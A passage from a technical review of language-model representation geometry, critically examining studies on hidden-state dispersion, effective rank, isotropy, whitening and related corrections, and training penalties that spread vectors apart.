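In another experiment, Li and colleagues tracked very similar contexts during training. They found 500 ten-token sequences that each occur at least 100 times in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and grouped 100 of the passages leading up to each sequence into a cluster. They then trained the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B further on WikiText-103. As the loss fell, the clusters' centres moved farther apart, and each context moved farther from the centre of its own cluster.

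Better prediction therefore pushes related texts apart as well as unrelated ones. Confidence can't easily explain the spread within clusters, because all the contexts in a cluster have the same next ten tokens, and confident predictions of the same token should bring hidden states together. A shrinking common offset could explain it, since that would increase every cosine distance. The model may also have learned to tell individual passages apart, since it saw them up to five times.

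### Right and wrong answers

Li and colleagues also tested whether dispersion tracks correct answers. They divided test questions by whether a model answered them correctly, then drew sets of 100 questions with a chosen share of correct answers, from 0 to 100 per cent, and measured the dispersion of the final-layer hidden states. The table shows the dispersion for three Llama models, first for the all-correct sets and then for the all-incorrect sets.

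| Test | 1B | 3B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.058 / 0.043 | 0.153 / 0.092 | 0.140 / 0.080 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.061 / 0.040 | 0.144 / 0.090 | 0.118 / 0.079 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 0.035 / 0.030 | 0.071 / 0.051 | 0.075 / 0.051 |
| QuAIL (reading comprehension) | 0.194 / 0.188 | 0.126 / 0.101 | 0.089 / 0.066 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.729 / 0.708 | 0.727 / 0.716 | 0.711 / 0.693 |

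Correctly answered questions are more dispersed than incorrectly answered ones in all fifteen comparisons, but this pattern does not hold between models. On MMLU, the 3B model's wrong answers are more dispersed than the 1B model's right ones, and on QuAIL, dispersion falls as the models get larger.

Dispersion also rises almost without exception as the share of correct answers increases, but this adds little to the two extremes. In a set with a share p of correct answers, the expected dispersion is

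D = p²·D₁ + (1 − p)²·D₀ + 2p(1 − p)·D₁₀

where D₁ is the average distance between two correctly answered questions, D₀ between two wrongly answered ones, and D₁₀ between one of each. For the 8B model on MMLU, D₁ = 0.1395, D₀ = 0.0801 and D₁₀ = 0.1274 reproduce all eleven reported values to within 0.002. A smooth rise follows whenever D₁₀ lies between the other two.

Li and colleagues argue that dispersion captures more than confidence, because the perplexity of the questions hardly differed between easy and hard sets. But a question's perplexity measures how predictable its wording is. The relevant confidence is the probability the model gives to its answer, which they didn't compare between the sets.

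The answer options may also contribute to the difference in dispersion. If a model tends to choose the same letter when it is unsure, its wrong answers will have similar hidden states, while its correct answers will be spread over all the letters. On IFEval, the only one of the five tests without answer options, the all-correct sets are at most 3 per cent more dispersed than the all-wrong ones. In eleven of the twelve other comparisons, the difference is between 16 and 74 per cent.

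Li and colleagues suggest using dispersion to find questions that a model is likely to get wrong. But a single question has no dispersion, so someone would first have to sort the questions into groups by other means. They also fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from dispersion, using labels for 20 per cent of MMLU, and used labels for another 10 per cent to choose the type of curve. On the remaining 70 per cent, the curve's predictions were off by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on average. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so using the accuracy on the labelled 20 per cent as the estimate for the rest would typically be off by less than one point. The curve could be more useful for a new set of questions that is easier or harder than the labelled one, provided the relation between dispersion and accuracy stays the same.

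### Choosing between models

The same study proposes a measure for comparing models without running them, based on the output embeddings. For mathematics, this "dispersion gap" is the average distance between the embeddings of digits plus the average distance between digits and everyday words. Li and colleagues report that it ranks nine Qwen checkpoints perfectly by their accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their detailed results list eight checkpoints, which give these gaps:

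| Model | Accuracy on MATH (%) | Gap, Euclidean distance | Gap, cosine distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.0 | 2.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.8 | 2.59 | 1.41 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.9 | 2.64 | 1.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.4 | 2.09 | 1.32 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8 | 2.15 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.6 | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.9 | 2.21 | 1.25 |

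Ranking the models by gap gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy within each model size, but not across sizes. Over all eight models, the rank correlation between gap and accuracy is 0.43 with Euclidean distances and 0.14 with cosine distances, whereas the paper reports more than 0.95.

Within each size, the later models are further-trained versions of the earlier ones, so the gap may mostly reflect how much mathematical text a model has trained on. The gap does not grow in proportion to accuracy. From Qwen2.5-1.5B to its Math version, the Euclidean gap grew by 21 per cent and accuracy rose by 15 points. From the Math version to the distilled model, the gap grew by only 2 per cent, while accuracy rose by 34 points.

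For code, the gap is measured with programming keywords instead of digits. With Euclidean distances, it ranks two Llama 2 and two CodeLlama models correctly by performance. With cosine distances, the weakest of the four, Llama2-7B, has the largest gap, at 1.93 against 1.91 for CodeLlama-7B. The Euclidean ranking therefore depends on the embeddings' lengths.

Li and colleagues also measured the gap at 30 training checkpoints of one model, OLMo-7B. The gap's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 on school mathematics problems and 0.95 on programming tasks. But any two quantities that rise steadily during training correlate strongly across checkpoints, even if neither affects the other.

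### Choosing what to store for nearest-neighbour prediction

A nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, stores hidden states from a collection of texts together with the token that followed each one. To make a prediction, it finds the stored hidden states closest to the current one and mixes their next tokens into the model's own prediction. Someone building such a model has to choose which vectors to store. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the most dispersed ones, and they compared two candidates in the last layer of four GPT-2 models, using 100 passages each:

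| Model | Dispersion after attention | Dispersion after the feed-forward network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The vectors after attention are more dispersed in all four models. This fits a 2023 study by Xu, Alon and Neubig, which found that storing these vectors often gives lower perplexity. But Li and colleagues measured only dispersion and didn't build the nearest-neighbour models. Their evidence is therefore a single comparison between two options, with the same result in four closely related models.

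kNN-LMs normally search by Euclidean distance, which doesn't change when the same offset is added to every vector, including the current one. Such an offset does change dispersion, so low dispersion after the feed-forward network could come from an offset that doesn't affect the search.

### Models trained under controlled conditions

Kulkarni and colleagues provide a better test of whether geometry predicts performance, because their 108 models differ in known ways. They focused on the effective rank of the output embeddings. Models with higher effective rank tended to have lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank varied from 40 to 80 per cent of its maximum.

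The training settings explain much of this. As batch size increased, the rank consistently rose, while the loss first improved and then got worse. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the smallest models predicted best with weak decay. Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised the rank and made the loss worse. A higher rank can therefore accompany a better or worse loss, depending on which setting changes.

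These experiments are also relevant to the small Pythia models whose loss rose late in training as their output embeddings collapsed. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model to match Pythia-14M in everything except how it arranges its attention and feed-forward steps. Its loss didn't rise and its rank didn't collapse. A version trained with a small batch on less text ended up with a much lower rank, but its loss still didn't rise, so low rank alone doesn't cause the rise in loss.

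When Kulkarni and colleagues stored the finished models' weights at lower precision, the models with the lowest-rank embeddings lost the most accuracy. Some of the smallest of these models had predicted well before this step.

Comparisons across model families have a similar problem. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning et al., 2025) tested 18 models with a measure that rises as the hidden states fill less volume, −½ Σ log λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the covariance eigenvalues. Across all the models, its rank correlation was 0.935 with model size but only 0.445 with overall ability. Within single families, the correlation with ability was between 0.83 and 1. The measure tends to grow with width because it adds one term per dimension, and small eigenvalues make these terms large. Larger models in a family are usually both wider and better, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

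### Expansion and compression during pretraining

Hidden states can also become concentrated in fewer directions while a model improves. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo-2 and Pythia models through pretraining. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web passages and computed two measures from the centred covariance of the final-layer hidden states. RankMe is the entropy-based effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the variance in component i. αReQ is the exponent α when the covariance eigenvalues are approximated as λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). A higher α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer components.

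During training, RankMe first collapses while the learning rate warms up, then expands to two or three times its lowest value, and then falls again as the variance concentrates in the leading components. Some models go through further rounds of expansion and compression.

The study measured memorisation by comparing Pythia's probabilities with those of a model that only counts which tokens follow each sequence in the training data. Their agreement peaked late in the expansion phase. Accuracy on SciQ, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both expansion and compression. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without answer options, it rose mostly during compression. Kulkarni and colleagues reverse these findings when citing them, linking low effective rank to memorisation and high rank to generalisation.

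Over whole training runs, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe in six models, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. These figures combine all the training phases, so they don't show the period when rank and accuracy rose together. The study describes its findings as primarily correlational.

Low-variance directions can still matter when representations are compressed. In the study, keeping only the ten leading components of Pythia-1B's hidden states reduced accuracy on SciQ from 83.8 to 22.5 per cent, roughly the accuracy of guessing among four options. Removing only those ten components gave 84.9 per cent. The other five models showed the same pattern.

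A small linear model trained by gradient descent reproduced the three phases. In it, each direction's singular value changes at a rate proportional to its size, so directions that are already strong can grow fastest. Compression appeared only if some classes were more frequent than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, but the linear model leaves out attention, so the result shows only that these conditions can be enough to cause compression.

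Training after pretraining can raise or lower RankMe. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RankMe rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a set of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to find a correct answer within 16 attempts but less likely to do so within 256, so whether the lower RankMe went with better performance depends on the number of attempts.

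### Why dispersion can rise while effective rank falls

Dispersion depends on the offset, but RankMe does not, because the hidden states are centred first. Suppose the offset has a squared length of 9, and the deviations from it have a variance of 0.01 in each of 100 directions. The total variance is 1, so the average cosine is about 0.9, the dispersion is about 0.1 and RankMe is 100. If the variance in ten of these directions grows to 0.81 and nothing else changes, the total variance rises to 9 and the dispersion to about 0.5. RankMe, however, drops to about 17, because those ten directions now account for most of the variance.

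Multiple-choice questions may provide a real case of this. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) measured the IsoScore of hidden states at the last token of the prompt in five models. The score rose through the early layers to a peak of only about 0.012, then fell sharply between two consecutive layers in the middle or later part of the network. At the same point, the hidden states separated into clusters by answer letter. Across tasks and prompt formats, accuracy was higher when the fall was steeper (rank correlation of −0.84 between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy).

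The centres of four clusters differ in at most three directions, so moving the clusters apart concentrates the variance and lowers IsoScore. Moving them apart can also raise dispersion, because the hidden states of questions with different answers become less similar. This would make the finding compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who saw higher dispersion for correctly answered questions, although they measured the final layer.

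Coskun and colleagues also removed the ten leading components at the layer just after isotropy falls. Accuracy dropped by up to 40 per cent, though Qwen3-8B mostly recovered in later layers. They take this as evidence that the fall in isotropy is necessary. But the leading components at that layer probably carry the answer, so removing them deletes information as well as raising IsoScore. Removing ten components at the layers before the fall also changed isotropy but had little effect on accuracy.

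The leading directions can also be ones that the output layer barely uses. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* reports that in small Pythia models, a few dominant directions in the late layers drift away from those used by the output embeddings. These dominant directions mask information that is useful for prediction without destroying it, and removing them reveals the match with the output layer again. Measures based only on eigenvalues can't detect this because they depend on how much variance a direction has, not on how the model uses it.

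## Corrections applied after training: centring and whitening

The usual corrections change the geometry of a model's embeddings without retraining the model, and they need only the mean and covariance of a sample of vectors. They help most when people compare vectors by cosine similarity with no further training, as in search, but they can worsen results when the vectors are used for clustering or classification.

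### Four corrections

Centring subtracts the mean vector μ from every vector, which removes the common offset. Its effect on a search shows up in the dot product of a centred query q and a centred document d:

(q − μ)·(d − μ) = q·d − μ·d − q·μ + ‖μ‖²

For a given query, the last two terms are the same for every document. The term −μ·d lowers the scores of documents that lie close to the mean direction. If the search uses cosine similarity, centring also affects the ranking by changing the lengths of the document vectors.

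Component removal also subtracts each vector's projection onto the first few principal components, as Mu and Viswanath did with static word vectors. Unlike the other corrections, it permanently deletes the information in those components.

Standardising, which Timkey and van Schijndel tried on hidden states, gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1. But the coordinates can still be correlated, so the cloud of vectors can be stretched along a diagonal.

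Full whitening removes the correlations too. Write the covariance matrix as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and Λ contains their variances λᵢ. With vectors written as rows, whitening computes

z = (x − μ)W, where W = UΛ^(−1/2)

Whitening projects each centred vector onto the principal directions and divides each projection by the standard deviation along that direction, √λᵢ. Every direction then has variance 1, which gives an IsoScore of 1.

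A variant called ZCA whitening multiplies the whitened vectors by Uᵀ, which rotates them back towards the original axes. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) uses ZCA because it changes the vectors as little as possible. But rotation preserves cosines, so both versions give the same cosine comparisons.

For example, a two-dimensional cloud might have mean (10, 10), variance 5 in each coordinate, and covariance 4 between them. Its principal directions are then the two diagonals, with variances 9 and 1. The table shows how each correction changes the vectors a = (14, 12) and b = (12, 14).

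| Correction | a becomes | b becomes | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (14, 12) | (12, 14) | 0.99 |
| Centring | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 0.80 |
| Standardising | (1.79, 0.89) | (0.89, 1.79) | 0.80 |
| Centring and removing the top component | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Whitening | (1.41, 1.41) | (1.41, −1.41) | 0 |

Standardising adds nothing to centring here because both coordinates already have the same variance. Whitening divides the component along the first diagonal by 3 and leaves the component along the second unchanged, so the direction in which a and b differ counts as much as the one they share.

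### Noise in low-variance directions

The answer 0 is better than 0.80 if the second diagonal carries meaning, because whitening has then uncovered a difference that the dominant direction obscured. If the second diagonal is only noise, a and b mean the same thing and whitening has made them look unrelated. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so whitening can't distinguish them.

Whitening can do much more damage in high dimension. Suppose ten directions each have a signal variance of 99 and a noise variance of 1, and ninety other directions contain only noise, also with variance 1. Noise makes up 9 per cent of the total variance, and two texts with the same signal and independent noise have an expected cosine of about 0.91. Whitening gives all hundred directions equal variance, which raises the noise share to 90 per cent and lowers the expected cosine to about 0.10.

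Keeping only the ten leading directions after whitening would raise it to 0.99. BERT-whitening, a 2021 method, includes this option. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as keeping only the first β columns of W, which also gives the vectors fewer dimensions and makes searches faster. But this works only if the signal is in the high-variance directions.

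Another safeguard is to add a small constant ε to every eigenvalue before inverting it. Ono and colleagues use ε = 0.001, so a direction with variance 0.000001 is stretched by a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000. They didn't test how much this choice affects their results.

### Gains in sentence similarity

Whitening became popular through tests of semantic textual similarity, in which people rate how close two sentences are in meaning. A method's score is the rank correlation between the similarities it computes and the human ratings, usually multiplied by 100. BERT-flow (2020) trained an invertible neural network to map BERT's sentence embeddings to a normal distribution. BERT-whitening replaced the network with the formula above, which needs no training.

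*WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening raised the average score on seven such tests from 62.97 to 67.77 for BERT-base, from 59.53 to 67.17 for RoBERTa-base and from 61.10 to 68.25 for SpanBERT-base. On one of the tests, SICK, scores fell for all three models, with BERT-base dropping from 63.75 to 60.43.

For static word vectors, the mean and covariance also depend on how much each word counts. An ordinary average over the vocabulary gives "the" the same weight as a word that occurs once in a million. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights each word by its frequency p(w) instead:

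μ = Σ p(w)·w

Word vectors can be centred and whitened using a mean and covariance that weight each word by its frequency, so that the correction fits the words that make up most of a text. On sentence-level tests, this weighting raised the scores for whitening from 52.21 to 66.92 with one set of word vectors and from 56.03 to 66.50 with another. It raised the scores for centring less, from 45.17 to 52.25 and from 55.85 to 58.84. Hidden states sampled from running text need no such weighting, because frequent words already appear in the sample more often.

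Encoders fine-tuned for similarity usually don't benefit from whitening. These models learn from pairs of related texts to bring related vectors together and push others apart. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that whitening improved similarity scores for BERT and LLaMA but not for SimCSE, AnglE or OpenAI's embeddings. Ono and colleagues found that STS-B scores fell for two SimCSE models, from 0.840 to 0.786 and from 0.845 to 0.811.

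Plain models don't always gain either. In the same tests, GPT-2's score rose from 0.428 to 0.596, but BERT's fell from 0.633 to 0.578. *WhiteningBERT*, however, reports a gain of almost ten points for BERT on this test. The text used to estimate the covariance may matter. Ono and colleagues used Wikipedia, and suggest that a mismatch with the SimCSE models' fine-tuning data could explain those models' losses.

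### Encoders with dominant coordinates

Parupudi identified the encoders for which cosine is a problem. The study scored nineteen encoders on seven datasets with nineteen similarity measures. One of the measures, a rank correlation, replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and then correlates the ranks. If the same coordinate is the largest in two 768-dimensional vectors, it adds only about 0.004 to their rank correlation, however large it is, but it can supply nearly all of their cosine.

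The study calls an encoder crowded if a single coordinate holds more than 1 per cent of the total variance. In the nine crowded encoders, the rank-based measure's rank correlation with the labels was on average 0.053 higher than cosine's. In the other ten, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001. Across all nineteen, the best alternative tended to gain more over cosine when the largest coordinate held a larger share of the variance (rank correlation 0.86).

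An encoder can have a high average cosine without being crowded. E5-large has an average cosine of 0.696 but belongs to the group in which cosine works well, because a constant offset hardly changes the order of the scores.

Parupudi then removed the leading principal components and retested cosine. In the crowded encoders, its average correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.364 with one component removed and to 0.417 with ten. Removing ten also eliminated 87 per cent of the alternatives' advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10 per cent, so the loss of ten dimensions is unlikely to explain the effect by itself. In the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten components lowered cosine's score by 0.014 because they carried useful information. As Parupudi notes, the removal also deletes whatever else those components contain, so it isn't a clean test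 of cause.

Similarity search can also be used to select training data. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of 2 million examples, choosing those closest by cosine similarity to questions from the target tests. With unwhitened embeddings, the model averaged 82.60 on four tests, about the same as with a random selection (82.58). With whitened embeddings, it averaged 83.96, slightly above the 83.25 it reached when trained on all 2 million examples. Each figure is an average of five runs, and selecting 100,000 examples gave a similar result.

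### Input format

In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) added audio to an existing embedding model for text, images and video. They left that model unchanged and trained a small network to map each sound clip close to the embedding of its caption. Before training, they standardised the caption embeddings coordinate by coordinate. They avoided full whitening because it would mix the coordinates, and users of the model can shorten its vectors by keeping only the first coordinates.

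The gain from standardising depended on the input format. With bare captions and instructions, two random caption embeddings had an average cosine of 0.946, and standardising raised recall, the share of clips with a correct caption among the ten nearest, from 47.5 to 59.0 per cent. With the chat format used to train the base model, the average cosine was 0.61 to 0.64, and standardising raised recall from 59.3 to 62.6 per cent. Tonmoy and colleagues estimated that switching to the chat format by itself added 14.5 points.

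The gains of 11.5 and 3.3 points are not strictly comparable, because the bare comparison used about 4,000 clips and the native one used 131,000 training pairs. The smaller gain is also uncertain, because each result comes from a single run and recall on 883 test clips has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The audio network learned to match the standardised vectors, so the correction was not applied purely after training.

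### Tests of bias in word vectors

Social scientists use cosine similarity to measure stereotypes in word vectors. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, by how close they are to two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each target word w, it computes

s(w) = average cosine with set A − average cosine with set B

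The effect size is the difference in average s between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words.

Ono and colleagues applied ten of these tests to seven models, before and after whitening. In GPT-2, whitening lowered the average cosine between random vectors from 0.997 to 0.001. Of the 70 test results, 12 stopped being significant after whitening and 10 became significant. Eight of the 12 that lost significance came from tests comparing European-American and African-American names. In GPT-2, the test of musical instruments and weapons reversed direction, from −0.87 to 1.05, so instruments became the more pleasant set.

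A high average cosine cannot cause these changes by itself. If anisotropy turned every cosine c into α + βc, with β positive, the effect size would stay the same, because α would cancel in s(w) and β would cancel when the test divides by the standard deviation. Whitening changes the results because it gives directions different weights. Consistent with this, the models' average cosines show no clear relation to the number of tests whose results changed. RoBERTa's results, with an average cosine of 0.954, changed on one test of ten, while word2vec's, with 0.059, changed on three.

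Independent evidence favours the whitened results for GPT-2. Whitening raised the correlation between the model's word similarities and human ratings from 0.263 to 0.620 on one standard list and from 0.097 to 0.411 on another. For word2vec, the correlation rose slightly on one list and fell slightly on the other, which gives little reason to prefer the whitened results. Ono and colleagues didn't test centring or component removal alone. For the Transformers, they also estimated the whitening matrix from sentences but applied it to word vectors, which may have a different mean and covariance. They recommend reporting results both with and without whitening.

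### Clusters

Texts on the same topic often form clusters, and whitening can hide them. Suppose two equally large clusters in 100 dimensions have their centres at +10 and −10 along the first axis, with variance 1 in every direction within each cluster. The average squared distance is 200 within a cluster and 600 between clusters. The gap between the centres raises the total variance along the first axis to 101, so whitening shrinks that axis by a factor of about 10. The average squared distances become about 198 within a cluster and 202 between clusters, so a clustering algorithm that relies on distance can barely detect the two groups.

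In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue that isotropy and clustering conflict in general. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which is high when points are close to their own cluster and far from others. According to their proof, a high IsoScore requires all distances to be large, including those within clusters, so a set of points can't be both isotropic and well clustered.

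The proof's conclusion is too strong because it leaves out the length of the variance vector, which turns IsoScore into a measure of total variance. The real IsoScore doesn't change when all distances are scaled by the same factor. Three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, for example, are perfectly separated yet have equal variance in every direction of the plane. The same is possible with d + 1 clusters in d dimensions.

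Tight clusters and a high IsoScore conflict when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions. The centres of K clusters differ in at most K − 1 directions. If the clusters are tight, the participation ratio can't be much above K − 1, so IsoScore in n dimensions can't be much above (K − 2)/(n − 1). For ten clusters in 768 dimensions, this limit is about 0.01.

Mickus and Attieh directly adjusted sentence and word embeddings to suit a linear classifier. Over 1,000 steps on each of four tasks, the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell, with correlations between the two of −0.81 to −0.98. Correlations this strong are expected when two quantities both change steadily during training. The experiments do confirm that fitting labels concentrates variance. However, they used no held-out data, and Mickus and Attieh acknowledge that enforcing isotropy could still help a classifier generalise. They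 also cite a 2023 study by Ait-Saada and Nadif in which highly anisotropic embeddings gave good clusters of texts.

One suggestion is that isotropy helps in similarity tests because those tests need graded judgements. Tight clusters would make most cosines either very high or very low.

### Trained classifiers

A linear classifier can learn to undo whitening. It scores a vector as x·c + b, with learned weights c and a learned constant b. Since x = μ + zW⁻¹, the same score in terms of the whitened vector z is

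z·(W⁻¹c) + (μ·c + b)

This is again a linear classifier, with different weights and a different constant. If W is invertible, any boundary between classes that is possible before whitening is therefore still possible afterwards. In the two-cluster example, the centres are 20 within-cluster standard deviations apart along the first axis both before and after whitening, so a classifier can separate the clusters equally well. Cosine has no learned weights to compensate for anisotropy, so similarity search has more to gain from a correction.

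Training can still give different results, because most classifiers are regularised, which favours small weights. In the earlier two-dimensional cloud, a weight of 1/3 along the wide diagonal changes the score by 1 per standard deviation, while the narrow diagonal needs a weight of 1. A penalty on squared weights is therefore nine times as large for the narrow direction. After whitening, the penalties are equal, so the classifier can fit noise in narrow directions more easily. Stopping training early has a similar effect to the penalty, because gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions.

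Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening reduced classification accuracy in almost every case. They tested eight models on seven classification tasks, using a classifier with no hidden layer, and averaged the results over five whitening methods. Average accuracy fell from 79.47 to 76.28 per cent for BERT, from 84.45 to 77.29 for OpenAI's embeddings and from 81.45 to 66.24 for LLaMA. They report a loss for every model and dataset, but their results include one gain, from 82.66 to 82.80 for AnglE-BERT on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type.

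The size of the datasets probably explains much of this. These are the losses, in percentage points, on the six tasks that classify single sentences or phrases:

| Dataset | Samples | BERT (768 dimensions) | LLaMA (4,096 dimensions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CR | 3,777 | 4.0 | 29.6 |
| TREC | 5,956 | 3.0 | 29.5 |
| SST-F | 8,544 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| MPQA | 10,608 | 2.2 | 10.5 |
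| MR | 10,664 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

LLaMA lost almost 30 points on the two smallest datasets and 10 to 12 on the others. Forooghi and colleagues' algorithm estimates the covariance from the same vectors it transforms, and CR has fewer samples than LLaMA has dimensions. Whitening such a small sample can erase everything that distinguishes the texts. For example, whitening turns any three points in a plane into an equilateral triangle, unless they lie on a line. More generally, if whitening leaves out the directions with zero variance, N points in at least N − 1 dimensions normally end up equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(N − 1) between every pair. The effect is weaker but still present when there are somewhat more samples than dimensions.

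These losses are therefore good evidence against whitening a small dataset with its own covariance. They are weaker evidence against using a whitening matrix estimated from a large separate collection, such as the 100,000 samples that Ono and colleagues used. One could separate the two effects by whitening LLaMA's embeddings with such a matrix and tuning the classifier's regularisation separately for raw and whitened vectors.

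### Whitening within classes

A classifier can also use whitening without shrinking the differences between classes. It subtracts the class mean from each example before computing the covariance, so the covariance measures only variation within classes. In the two-cluster example, this covariance is already the same in all directions, so whitening with it would leave the clusters as they are.

Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, tested this with shrinkage linear discriminant analysis (LDA). With only a few labelled examples, the within-class covariance is unreliable, so the method blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix. Qu compared it with a tuned linear classifier and with nearest centroid, which assigns a text to the class with the closest mean. The tests covered four datasets with 2, 3, 5 or 10 examples per class, which makes 16 settings for each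 encoder. These are the accuracies on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 classes, with five examples per class:

| Encoder | Linear classifier | Nearest centroid | Shrinkage LDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM | 0.797 | 0.768 | 0.771 |
| BGE-large | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.720 | 0.602 | 0.760 |

For E5-Mistral, shrinkage LDA beat the linear classifier and nearest centroid in all 16 settings, by an average of 3.1 and 7.1 points respectively. For BGE-large, it did worse than nearest centroid in all 16, and for MiniLM it matched or beat nearest centroid in only four. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference, because reducing E5-Mistral's vectors from 4,096 to 1,024 dimensions lowered its score in the table only from 0.760 to 0.754.

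Parupudi's results may explain this, since E5-Mistral is one of the crowded encoders in that study, while MiniLM and BGE-large are well spread. But E5-Mistral is the only encoder of its kind in Qu's comparison, and Qu didn't test whether dominant coordinates cause the gain. Even with whitening, E5-Mistral remains less accurate than BGE-large in the table. More labels reduce both the gap between the encoders and the benefit of whitening, because a classifier with enough examples can learn suitable weights itself.

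### Isotropy that depends on the task

Some encoders produce more or less isotropic vectors for the same text, depending on the prompt. These models read an instruction along with the text, such as a request to classify its sentiment or to find relevant passages. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia texts through several such encoders and measured IsoScore for each type of prompt:

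| Prompt | gte-Qwen2 | E5-Mistral | Nomic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.156 |
| Clustering | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.136 |
| Search query | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.211 |
| Passage to be searched | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.193 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.213 |

For gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584 dimensions, these scores correspond to a participation ratio of about 20 with classification prompts and 280 with search queries. This is consistent with the prompt making the model keep mainly the distinctions the task needs. Search has to distinguish many topics, so it needs more directions than sorting texts into a few classes.

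Shortening the vectors hurt search more than classification. On classification, gte-Qwen2 lost very little accuracy when cut to its first 8 coordinates. With 2 it scored 76.34, more than E5-large did with all 1,024 (75.69). On search, it lost about 1.5 points even with 512 coordinates. Random selections of coordinates gave similar results, so the useful information wasn't confined to the first few.

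Tsukagoshi and Sasano's results show that no single IsoScore target would suit every use of the same encoder. They don't show that low isotropy improves classification, because the experiments changed the prompt, which alters the content of the vectors as well as their isotropy. Whitening the classification vectors would raise their IsoScore to 1, but mainly by stretching them along thousands of directions that are hardly needed for classification.

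## Experiments that spread vectors out during training

Gao and colleagues, who described representation degeneration in 2019, proposed countering it by adding the average cosine between token embeddings to the training loss, so that embeddings with similar directions raise the loss. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues argued that this cosine penalty can't always prevent degeneration, and proposed a different penalty called Laplacian regularisation. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the embedding matrix so that its singular values fall off slowly. *Shrink the longest* (Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky, 2025) reports that when Ding and colleagues tested such methods in 2022 on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, none of them gave consistent improvements.

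### The dispersion loss

Liu and colleagues designed their penalty for hidden states, to counteract condensation in small models. It starts from the angle between two hidden states of the same text, as a fraction of a half-turn:

D(i, j) = arccos(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)) / π

D is 0 for vectors with the same direction, 1/2 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. The dispersion loss is

L_disp = log Σ exp(−D(i, j)/τ), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

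and training minimises the usual prediction loss plus λ·L_disp. The default settings are τ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

To compute the loss, the code scales each hidden state to length 1, computes the cosine between every two hidden states in a text, and converts the cosines to angles, leaving out each vector's pairing with itself. It then subtracts a constant, which turns the sum into an average. Liu and colleagues do this at every layer and combine the results.

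With that constant subtracted, the loss is 0 if all vectors point the same way and about −0.5 if they are all perpendicular, which is close to the minimum for a long text. The loss is about −0.38 for a centred needle, so minimizing it favours perpendicular vectors over a needle, although the average cosine is about 0 for both. With λ = 0.1, going from complete condensation to perpendicular vectors lowers the total loss by only 0.05 per layer.

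Using angles instead of cosines also pushes nearly parallel vectors apart more strongly. Rotating one vector slightly away from another increases the angle between them by the same amount wherever the rotation starts, but lowers their cosine in proportion to the sine of that angle. At a cosine of 0.99, the sine is 0.14, so a cosine penalty pushes about a seventh as hard as it does on perpendicular vectors.

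The number of pairs grows with the square of the text length, but using a random sample of tokens can reduce the computation. In the experiments on continued training, the loss added 3 to 5 per cent to training time.

Liu and colleagues also tried three variants:

- Decorrelation standardises the coordinates and penalises the squared correlations between them.
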